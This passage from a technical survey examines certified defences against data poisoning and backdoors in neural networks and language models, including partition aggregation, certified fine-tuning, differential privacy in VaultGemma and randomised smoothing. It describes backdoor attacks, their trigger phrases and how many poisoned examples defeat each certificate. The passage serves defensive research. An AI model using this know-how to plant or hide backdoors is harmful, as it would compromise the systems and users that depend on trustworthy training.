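Zonotopes are one option between boxes and exact solving. A zonotope is like a box with slanted sides, and it can record that two quantities rise and fall together. If a parameter is 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1, and its gradient depends on the same e, subtracting the gradient from the parameter cancels part of the uncertainty. This avoids the runaway growth in the earlier one-parameter example.

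Multiplying two uncertain quantities produces terms such as e², which a zonotope can't represent. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) replaces these with linear terms at each step of gradient descent and merges terms to keep the description from growing. Both operations are sound, but they loosen the enclosure somewhat. The paper also shows that if a training step maps a zonotope to itself, the zonotope encloses all the final weights that training could settle on. The bound would then not depend on the number of steps. For a large nonconvex network, it isn't clear that such a zonotope would exist and be small enough to be useful.

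Memory limits how much detail a zonotope can keep. A zonotope for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1,000 shared unknowns would require storing about 1.6 quadrillion numbers, compared with 3.2 trillion for a box. With one unknown for every parameter, it would require 2.6 × 10²⁴ numbers.

Training could also change the model in only a few directions. With 1,000 adjustable numbers and 1,000 steps, the exact problem would have just 1 million parameter variables. But if those numbers affect the early layers, units in all the later layers could still switch on or off, so the larger group of variables would remain. The saving is greatest when only the last layer changes, because its inputs are then fixed.

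Sosnin and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting the problem by training example as well as by time. A solver would bound each example's gradient separately, so many computers could share the work. But the solver would have to run at least twice for every parameter and example, and it would lose the connections between examples in the same batch. Such connections seem to matter, since dividing the half-moons run into windows lost much of the precision.

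Developers could also design training so that it is easier to certify. Interval methods for verifying finished networks already work much better when the developer has trained the network to keep its bounds tight. A similar approach to poisoning might mean choosing an architecture and update rule that limit how much a few examples can change the model. Tighter enclosures can't limit that change. In the half-moons experiment, flipping one of the 128 labels could noticeably move the boundary between the classes, and an exact solver could only measure the effect.

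## Certified fine-tuning of language models

Certificates against data poisoning exist for language models, but only for fine-tuning. The largest covers 249 added or removed examples in a dataset of 50,000, for the median request in a task where the model chooses a software tool. It relies on partition aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote over their outputs. Using this method for pretraining would leave each model with very little data.

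### The vote-margin rule

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number. That number determines the example's part, so adding or deleting one example never moves the others. The method trains one model on each part and outputs the answer that the most models give.

An added or deleted example can therefore affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With k such examples the lead shrinks by at most 2k, so the winner is safe if:

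votes for the top answer − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose the spam company splits its 10,000 emails among 25 models. Nineteen vote to send the fraudulent invoice to the spam folder and six vote for the inbox, a lead of 13. Each added or deleted email can flip at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two, so six such changes would still leave a lead of one. An edited email counts as two changes, because removing the old version can affect one model and adding the new version can affect another, so the guarantee covers only three edited emails.

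This rule avoids the problems of nonconvexity and training length because it doesn't analyze training. It assumes that one bad example gives the attacker full control of a model, so the shape of the loss function and the number of training steps don't matter, whereas AGT has to bound the effects of both. Partition aggregation only requires training to be repeatable, since otherwise a model trained on no poisoned data might still change its vote. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the data and fixing the random seeds.

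The drawback is that each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi certified the decisions on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images for MNIST, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn from a few examples.

### Stability and validity

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method from classifiers to models that write text. A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so a certificate for the tenth token does not hold if an attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on each token and add the winner to every model's text before the next vote. The certified budget for a passage is the smallest certified budget among its tokens.

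Certified fine-tuning can give guarantees for two properties, stability and validity. A passage is stable if no poisoning within the budget can change any of its tokens. This is strict, since even a harmless change of the first word from "You" to "To" violates it. An output is valid if no poisoning within the budget can turn it into one of a set of harmful outputs named in advance. Validity allows any rewording that avoids the harmful text. In one example, the safe answer tells the user to clean a surface with bleach and water, and the harmful one says to mix bleach with ammonia.

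Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) calculates how many examples an attacker would need to get a particular harmful token as output. Suppose 19 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". The attack that needs the fewest examples always moves a vote from whichever other word has the most votes to "ammonia".

| Models changed | "water" | "detergent" | "ammonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
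| 1 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

"Water" leads by only two votes, so its stability isn't certified against even one change. The attacker needs four changes to make "ammonia" win, so validity holds against three. Applying the 2k + 1 rule to "water" and "ammonia" alone would certify validity against only two changes. TPA certifies it against three because it also counts the votes "ammonia" needs to overtake "detergent".

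Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this calculation appears to contain a slip. It starts from the harmful token's existing votes and never subtracts them, so it gives roughly the token's final vote count instead of the number of changes. The two are equal when the token starts with no votes. If the code follows the printed formula, the budgets are too high for harmful outputs that already have some votes.

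Validity also depends on someone listing the harmful outputs beforehand. A certificate against one dangerous sentence doesn't cover a paraphrase.

### Tool-calling with 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that must choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100. They then fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on each part, using LoRA either in all the layers or only in the last three.

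| Setup | Correct tool | Median certified radius | Time per request on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, LoRA in all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 models, LoRA in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

The radius is the number of examples an attacker would need to add or remove to change the chosen tool. A median of 249 is close to the maximum for 500 models, so nearly all of them chose the same tool on at least half of the requests. Each model was fine-tuned on only 100 examples, so much of that agreement probably comes from the base model they share.

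This budget is larger than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, but smaller than the 1,000 or so at which backdoors commonly worked in the *SilentCall* experiments on agents. It covers only about 124 examples if the attacker edits existing ones, because Ghitu and Wicker count each edit as one removal and one addition.

The ensemble picks the wrong tool a third of the time, and Ghitu and Wicker don't report how many choices are both correct and certified. They also compare the ensemble with a model that had no fine-tuning, not with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we don't know how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

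Any other valid tool call counted as harmful in this test, so validity here is nearly the same as stability. That suits tool-calling, where there are few possible answers and most changes matter.

Running the models in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but it would take hundreds of GPUs and wouldn't reduce the total computation. Training is much less of a problem, since Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed the whole ensemble in under two hours on one GPU.

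### Preference training with 20 models

The results are weaker for longer text. Ghitu and Wicker used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They divided Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and fine-tuned 20 copies of each of three models. With 20 copies, the basic rule can certify at most nine changes, and only when all 20 agree.

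The table shows how many tokens at the start of an answer, on average, the attacker provably can't change. The second figure in each cell is the result with a run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Model | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.1 / 8.1 | 1.4 / 3.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.8 / 8.3 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.3 / 8.0 | 2.1 / 4.5 | 0.5 / 1.3 |

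Eight tokens is about six words. Even with the run-off, a guarantee against nine poisoned examples covers little more than the first token, and fine-tuning attacks have needed far more than nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also had the models vote on five-token phrases, and found that later phrases were more robust than earlier ones because the models often fell into stock refusals such as "I can't help you with that". Those refusals are stable because they hardly depend on the prompt, so their robustness doesn't show that the models give useful answers.

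Validity held for longer. The harmful output was the less safe answer to each prompt in the dataset. On average, TPA certified that an attacker who could make one change couldn't induce this answer over the first 20 to 25 tokens. With nine changes, the guarantee covered the first eight or nine tokens. The tests favored the attacker by assuming that the model had already written the beginning of the harmful answer.

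#### The multi-turn certificate

Another certificate, for conversations, counts an attack as successful only if the attacker sustains the harmful output over several prompts with a single budget of changes. For example, the model would have to repeat its dangerous advice when the user asks "Are you sure?". With a budget of nine changes, this stricter condition raises the share of prompts on which the attacker provably can't induce the first harmful token from 26% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B, and from 55% to 99% for OLMo-1B. The lower figures still apply to an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

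The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with the lower ones. An attacker who controls nine of the 20 models controls their votes on every prompt, so attacking many prompts at once takes little extra effort. For OLMo-1B, an attacker who can choose a different nine models for each prompt can succeed on 45% of prompts. Nine models picked at random would still succeed on each of those prompts at least one time in seven. Some fixed choice of nine must therefore succeed on at least 6% of all prompts at once, but the reported figure allows for only 1%.

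A possible explanation is that the printed optimization problem lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the proof, the attacker gains nothing by using those models. If the code has the same error, the multi-turn validity results are too high.

#### Measured attacks

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a particular company or topic after the trigger "What do you think?". In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo-1B model and 5.7% on the ensemble. The certificate doesn't explain this improvement, because 10% of the data is enough to poison all 20 parts. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so each may have learned less of the backdoor.

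The paper concludes from its certificates that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference training. But the tool-calling test had 25 times as many models and much shorter answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

Another way to protect preference data is to remove the most suspicious examples. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) drops the K preference pairs with the greatest impact and trains on the rest. This may make an attack harder, but it doesn't prove that an attack would leave a given answer unchanged.

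### The clean-base assumption

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the models in an ensemble start as copies of the same base model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every model. The models might then vote unanimously for the attacker's answer, and the certificate would give that answer the largest possible radius. Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents showed that such backdoors can survive later training.

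The same problem arises within post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks on successive stages, including supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. A certificate for the preference data alone relies on the supervised data being clean. A developer could cover both stages by splitting each dataset into numbered parts and training each model only on the parts with its number. An attacker with k changes could then affect at most k models, however the changes were divided between the stages.

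Certificates for frozen models also take the pretrained model as given. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue et al., 2025) builds image classifiers on models such as CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The user supplies a few labelled images per class, and the model stays frozen, so there are no training steps to analyze. To classify a new image, the method measures its distance from each labelled one, discards the largest and smallest distances in each class, and combines the rest with the distance from the class's name. This limits how much a few poisoned images can change the result. On one standard set of photographs, the method certified 92% accuracy when an attacker could replace three of the labelled images, compared with 70% for an earlier method.

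Ghitu and Wicker also certify only one prompt at a time, and they list triggered backdoors among the open problems. A wide enough lead in the vote still protects a prompt that contains a trigger, provided that the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. But the developer can't run the vote in advance on every prompt that might contain an unknown trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers poisoned data and altered inputs together, though only for classifiers and only when the input changes by a limited amount.

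### Extending the method to pretraining

To remove the assumption that the base model is clean, a developer would have to partition the pretraining data too. A guarantee against 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data among 501 models would leave each with about 0.52 billion tokens.

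At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each model would have about 26 million parameters, for a total of 13 billion. The ensemble would take about as much computation to run as the single large model, and about 500 times less to train. But it would be less capable, because 501 tiny models would replace one large one, and a vote can't select an answer that hardly any of them can produce. Keeping every model at 13 billion parameters would take 501 times as much computation per generated token, and each model would still have very little training data.

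The developer needs even more models when their votes are split. If 80% vote for the top token and the rest for the runner-up, the lead is 60% of the votes, so the developer needs 835 models, each trained on 0.31 billion tokens. Small models trained on different texts would probably disagree more than this on anything difficult.

Protecting against edits to existing documents takes more models than protecting against added ones, because each edit counts as two changes. Covering 250 rewritten web pages would take 1,001 models. Assigning each page to a part of the training data by its address instead of its content would avoid the double counting, because a rewritten page would stay in the same part.

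#### Fewer models with stronger guarantees

This drawback comes partly from assuming that a single bad example can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest an attacker would need to overturn the ensemble's result. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels in the median case than 1,000 models certified under the usual assumption.

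If the same approach worked for pretraining, 11 models that all agreed could be enough to guarantee that 250 poisoned documents wouldn't change the majority vote. The attacker would have to change six votes, so it would be enough to prove that changing any one model's vote takes at least 42 poisoned documents. Each model would have about 24 billion training tokens instead of 0.52 billion.

But proving this for each model means analyzing its training, which partition aggregation was meant to avoid. Mohgaonkar and colleagues get exact answers by assuming that the networks are infinitely wide, which makes their training equivalent to a much simpler problem, and that the attacker can change only labels. For ordinary networks, they instead use AGT's parameter bounds, which they say can become vacuous within a few training iterations.

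Even if true, the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues wouldn't rule out a defence that needs far fewer models, because it puts partition aggregation only within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If that factor were 10, about 50 models could replace 501.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

A developer could try to avoid running hundreds of models by training a single student model on the ensemble's answers. The student would keep the guarantee in one special case, where the developer fixes the prompts in advance and the certificate shows that no poisoning within the budget can change any token of the answers. The student's training data would then be identical for every dataset within the budget. Training from the same clean starting point with the same random seed would therefore produce an identical student. This guarantee would be stronger than the ensemble's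 because it would cover every possible prompt, including those with triggers.

The published results are far from meeting this condition. With preference training, the certified part of an answer averaged about eight tokens at best, even against a single change. If the attacker could alter 1% of 50,000 answers, the developer would have to prove that the student withstands 500 poisoned examples, which is the same problem they started with. Dropping the uncertified answers doesn't solve this, because poisoning could also affect which answers pass the test.

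In experiments, distillation preserves much of the protection, even without a proof. Narang and colleagues trained two models to end their answers with a joke and to begin them with an unwanted word, which was different for each model. A student model trained on what both models supported kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and never used either opening word. The protection depends on how many models share the unwanted behavior. In a test with four models, where a token needed support from three, dangerous medical advice appeared in 1 of 80 answers when one model had learned it and in 36 of 80 when three had.

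### Reinforcement learning and adaptive attackers

Partition aggregation can in principle handle reinforcement learning, even though the model generates its own training data. The developer would divide the prompts instead of the answers and run a separate training process for each part. The vote-margin rule would not depend on what happened inside each process, but the processes couldn't share anything an attacker might influence. If they all used one reward model trained on human preferences, a few poisoned preferences could affect every vote.

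Automatic checks remove some of this risk. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* notes that when a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result, there are no outside preference labels to poison. An attacker might still be able to tamper with the prompts or the rule.

Feedback from live users is harder to partition. Suppose one poisoned comment changes one model's vote and thereby an answer shown to users. Honest users may respond differently to the new answer, and their responses become training data for the other models. The one poisoned comment can then affect many models, and the vote-margin rule no longer holds.

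Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study attackers who watch a model learn and adapt their poison as it changes. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the next example comes from the attacker, who knows the model's entire history. The certificate limits the average damage over a long run. It uses a function λ that gives a number to every possible parameter setting θ. With θ′ for the setting after the next step, the limit is:

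average damage ≤ the largest possible value of [damage at θ + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

The maximum is over all settings and all examples the attacker may choose. We can think of λ as the damage still to come from the current setting.

For example, suppose a program estimates a quantity whose true value is 0. Each new report z changes the estimate from θ to 0.9θ + 0.1z. Honest reports are always 0, but 5% of reports come from an attacker who can choose any z from 0 to 1. If the damage is θ and λ is 10θ, the expected λ after the next step is 9θ + 0.05z, so the bracket equals θ + 9θ + 0.05z − 10θ, or 0.05z. The average error therefore can't exceed 0.05, however long the program runs and however the attacker adapts. Unlike AGT's boxes, this limit doesn't loosen with each step.

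The difficulty is finding a suitable λ and computing the largest value. Bose and colleagues do both when estimating averages and training linear classifiers, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned in their image experiments. They also certify a reward model that predicts how helpful an answer is by applying linear weights to features from BERT, an older language model that stays frozen. They leave deep learning to future work. Their guarantee covers average loss, so it wouldn't rule out a change in the model's answer to a particular prompt.

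## Statistical certificates and hybrids

Adding random noise during training can limit how much a few poisoned examples change the probability of any outcome. Google used this method for the whole pretraining of its language model VaultGemma, but the resulting guarantee covers only about six short poisoned passages. Newer certificates give stronger guarantees with the same noise by combining the votes of many models, but researchers have tested them only on small image problems.

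### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy (DP) to stop trained models from revealing personal data. If nobody can tell from a spam filter whether a particular email was in its training set, that email can't have changed the filter much. This is also true of a poisoned email, so DP limits the effect it can have.

DP treats training as a random process that may produce a different model each time it runs on the same data. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes B:

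P(the model from D′ is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(the model from D is in B) + δ

Here ε measures how much one example can multiply a probability; it is not the distance limit of the bounded threat model. The extra allowance δ must be tiny for the guarantee to mean much. For the spam company, B could be the set of all filters that let the fraudulent invoice into the inbox. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and clean data produce such a filter in 1% of runs. One poisoned email can then raise that rate to at most 2.7%.

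The usual way to train a neural network with this property is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum.
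4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

One example can change the sum by at most C, and noise of a similar size makes such a change hard to detect.

This proof compares how likely each outcome is under the two datasets, so it doesn't need to enclose the reachable set. That set would contain every parameter setting for every dataset, because Gaussian noise can take any value. The comparison at each step holds for whatever parameters the run has reached, so the training loss can have any shape, and a small disturbance early in training can't make the bound grow exponentially. The privacy loss adds up over the steps, though, so a longer run needs more noise to reach the same ε.

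### Several poisoned examples

The definition covers one changed example, but applying it repeatedly covers more. Let P₀ be the probability of a bad outcome with clean data and P₁ the probability with one poisoned example, so that P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀ + δ. Adding another poisoned example gives:

P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

After k poisoned examples, the terms multiplying δ form a geometric series, and the bound is:

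P(bad) ≤ e^(kε) × P₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This is known as group privacy. Its advantage is that "bad" can describe any property of the trained model, such as "writes gibberish after this trigger, whatever the rest of the prompt". The bound can therefore cover every prompt at once, whereas a vote-margin certificate covers one at a time. It also still holds after any later training on clean data, because further processing that doesn't use the poisoned examples can't increase their influence. The disadvantage is that the bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples.

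### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1-billion-parameter model of the same name as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The paper reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It presents this as a privacy guarantee, but the group privacy formula also turns it into a certificate against poisoned pretraining data.

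Suppose that clean training would produce some bad behavior with a probability of one in a million. The formula then gives these limits:

| Poisoned units | Highest possible probability of the bad behavior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | Vacuous (the formula gives 120%) |

A smaller clean probability helps only up to a point. With 13 poisoned units, the δ term alone exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous even if clean training could never produce the behavior. With 250 units, the formula multiplies the clean probability by about 10²¹⁷.

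Sinha and colleagues' guarantee counts sequences of 1,024 tokens, not documents. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would occupy two or three sequences. Sinha and colleagues also sampled some documents up to seven times, and their guarantee counts each copy separately. Seven copies of a typical poisoned document would occupy at least 14 sequences, enough to make the bound vacuous.

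Replacing text uses twice as much of the budget as adding it. The guarantee compares the dataset with a version in which one sequence contributes nothing to training. Replacing a clean sequence with a poisoned one takes two such changes, from clean text to nothing and from nothing to poison. Three replaced sequences therefore give the 16% limit, and four give a vacuous one. The guarantee applies to the sequences that developers cut from the documents, not to the documents themselves. If an added document shifts where other documents are cut, every sequence that changes as a result also counts toward the budget.

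#### Quality and cost

The noise made VaultGemma much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without DP. The table compares both with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
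| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that models trained privately today are about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years ago. VaultGemma's writing is also less accurate than that of Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual scores of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B on science topics, and 43.2% and 51.9% on AI topics. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the training data and recipe of the older Gemma 2.

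Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. DP-SGD needs large batches because it adds noise once per batch, so the noise matters less when spread over more examples. Each batch held about 530 million tokens, more than five times DeepSeek's maximum batch size for V4-Pro. In total, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion to pretrain a model with 1,600 times as many parameters.

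### How a backdoor gets through the noise

A rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings suggests why DP protects against one poisoned sequence but not against hundreds. The noise multiplier σ was about 0.61. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction partly cancels out, and its total has a standard deviation of √100,000 × 0.61, or about 194 times the clipping length C. If the packed dataset had about 13 trillion tokens, the size Sinha and colleagues give for their training data, each sequence appeared in about four batches. A single poisoned sequence could then contribute at most 4C in that direction, about 2% of the noise's standard deviation. But 250 sequences that all pushed the same way could contribute 1,000C, about five times the standard deviation.

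DP is meant to allow this. A private model should forget what a single person wrote, but to be useful it must still learn patterns that many examples share, and a trigger phrase followed by gibberish in 250 documents is one such pattern.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens of about 1 million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorized text, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorized some. This is good evidence that individual sequences leave little trace, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor that the model learns from hundreds of sequences together.

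The bound assumes the worst possible attack, so a backdoor could still fail when the bound is vacuous, and only experiments can settle such cases. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They use it to study how DP-SGD affects a text backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA. They warn that a defence can reduce or increase other risks. For example, training a model to withstand altered inputs can make it leak more about its training data.

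A low success rate against DP-SGD might only mean that the noise made it harder for the model to learn anything. VaultGemma is bad at trivia, and it might resist a backdoor for the same reason. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary model of similar ability and try stronger attacks as well as the standard one.

DP offers no useful guarantee against Phantom Transfer, which poisons every example in the dataset, because DP lets a model learn widely shared patterns such as the trait.

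### Randomised smoothing over training sets

Noise can also go into the data before training. Randomised smoothing began as a way to protect finished models from altered inputs. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most common answer. According to Rose and Oprea, the first guarantees were derived using DP and were looser than necessary, and later work found the tightest possible ones for Gaussian noise.

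To defend against poisoning, researchers treat the whole training set as the input. They make many random versions of it by adding noise to the labels or images, or by sampling a subset of the examples. They then train a model on each version and combine the predictions by vote.

Bagging trains each model on a random selection of the data. Suppose each model is trained on 100 images drawn at random from MNIST's 60,000, and an attacker has replaced 60 of the 60,000. The chance that a model's selection contains any poisoned image is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The attack can therefore take at most 9.5 percentage points from the winner's expected share of the vote and give at most 9.5 to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 19 points is safe. As with partition aggregation, the drawback is that each model is trained on very little data.

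#### Combining selection with noise

Bagging assumes that a single poisoned image gives the attacker full control of a model. If the attacker can alter each image only slightly, noise can hide some of the alteration. Rose and Oprea give a general way to combine the effects of bagging and noise. Their method uses quantities called f-divergences to measure how much the random training sets produced from clean data differ from those produced from poisoned data.

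In the MNIST example, if the attacker can move each poisoned image by at most one standard deviation of the noise, a selection with one poisoned image changes the outcome by at most 38 percentage points instead of 100, and a selection with two changes it by at most 52. Weighting these limits by how often each case occurs lowers the overall limit from 9.5 points to 3.7, so a lead of 7.4 points is enough.

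The framework also adds noise to the test image to cover backdoors. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. Their clearest success was in distinguishing the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could alter 2% of the training images and add a trigger to the test image, moving each image by a total distance of at most 1. The method certified over 45% of test images, while RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to all the images without random selection, gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5% poisoning.

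MNIST has about 13,000 images of these two digits, so 2% is about 260 images, close to the 250 documents that backdoored language models. But 45% is a weak result for a two-way choice. MNIST has slightly more 1s than 7s, so a classifier that always answered "1" would be certifiably correct on over half of the test images, however much poison the attacker used.

Noise helped only against small alterations. On the full MNIST dataset, noise made the certificate much stronger when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1. At a distance of 2, the certificate was almost the same as when the attacker could replace the image completely. Without poisoning, plain bagging always had the highest accuracy. Label noise was especially harmful and improved results only for tasks with two classes.

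Training thousands of copies of a language model is possible only for brief fine-tuning. Adding Gaussian noise to text would also require a meaningful measure of distance between texts, which is also an obstacle for the bounded threat model.

### Getting more from DP-SGD

The group privacy formula uses one (ε, δ) pair, but the same noisy training run satisfies many such pairs, with a smaller ε requiring a larger δ. The full curve of these pairs is the run's privacy profile. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole curve to get tighter certificates.

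They also analyze a group of poisoned examples directly instead of adding them one at a time. For a budget of R changes, they compute a guarantee for each of the R + 1 possible splits between additions and removals, and take the weakest. Privacy profiles can be combined, so the same certificate can cover both poisoned training data and a small change to the test image if the developer also adds noise to the test image.

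Saxena and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from ResNet18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it with DP-SGD for at least eight passes over the data. Batches averaged 128 images, and σ was 3, about five times VaultGemma's value. They report higher certified accuracy than an earlier DP method against attacks that add or remove training images.

They also found an error in Liu and colleagues' earlier method, published in 2023. Its proof assumed that a group of r poisoned examples could change the sum of gradients by no more than a single example could, but the true limit is r times as large. Certificates based on that proof could therefore overstate the guarantee. Proofs about training can contain mistakes, so they are worth checking independently.

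#### How large the budget can be

Saxena and colleagues observe that, at these settings, their noisy training behaves almost like a single addition of Gaussian noise. This allows a rough estimate of the budget. Let p be the share of training runs whose models give the winning answer. After R additions or removals, that share is still at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ), where μ = R × sampling rate × √(number of steps)/σ

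Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For CIFAR-10, the sampling rate is 128/50,000 and eight passes take 3,125 steps, so μ is about 0.048 × R. The table starts from models that agree 99% of the time.

| Images added or removed | Lowest possible share for the winning answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 25 | 87% |
| 48 | 51% |
| 50 | 48% |

A majority is therefore safe against 48 changes but not against 50. This is much better than the VaultGemma formula allowed, but the two results certify different things. Here the attacker has to change the majority answer of many models, while the VaultGemma calculation limits the chance that a single released model is bad.

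The developer also has to show that 99% of runs agree. Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes 688 models if they all give the same answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this cost, but point out that developers can train the models in parallel and in advance.

Covering 250 changes would take about five times as much noise, or 26 times fewer steps. Using 27 times as much data would also be enough, because in this approximation the number of changes covered grows with the square root of the dataset's size if the batch size, the noise and the number of passes stay the same. That is encouraging for pretraining, where datasets are enormous. But noise is more harmful in larger models. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient, while the clipped gradient as a whole stays the same length, so the useful signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. Developers can compensate with larger batches,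 as Google did for VaultGemma, but this raises the sampling rate, which offsets some of the gain from more data.

Like the certificates for fine-tuned language models, this one takes the pretrained model as given. It covers the CIFAR-10 training images but not the ImageNet images used for pretraining.

### Limiting the poison in each batch

Statistics can also help methods that otherwise give certainty. For example, Sosnin and colleagues suggest that random batches could justify a smaller allowance per batch in AGT.

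Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and training uses each document once, in 25,000 random batches of 4,000. On average, a batch contains 250 × 4,000/100 million, or 0.01, poisoned documents. The chance that a particular batch contains at least four is about 4 in 10 billion. Multiplying by 25,000 batches gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that at least one batch does. The table shows the same calculation for other allowances.

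| Poisoned documents allowed per batch | Chance that some batch exceeds this | Total allowed over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 25,000 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 75,000 |
| 250 | 0 | 6,250,000 |

An allowance of three is 83 times smaller than the original 250 and adds a very small risk. But AGT still has to widen the box at every step as if three documents were poisoned, although about 99% of batches contain no poison.

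Under the earlier formula, n replaced examples in a batch of b widen each parameter's range by at least 2αnκ/b. Allowing three replaced examples per batch therefore widens it by at least 37.5ακ over 25,000 steps. If AGT could count each of the 250 documents exactly once, the minimum would be 0.125ακ, or 300 times smaller.

The smaller allowance also does not change how interval arithmetic multiplies the existing width. If the width grew by 0.1% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 70 billion over the run. Reducing the additions to the width by a factor of 83 would mean the interval reached any given width only about 4,400 steps later.

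DP-SGD makes better use of random batches because its analysis averages over how many poisoned examples each batch might contain. A batch that probably contains none therefore weakens the guarantee very little.

A developer could keep the attacker from influencing or predicting the data order by collecting all the documents first and then choosing a random order. Batching documents by source or date would not work, because the attacker's documents might then arrive together.

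### What the probability refers to

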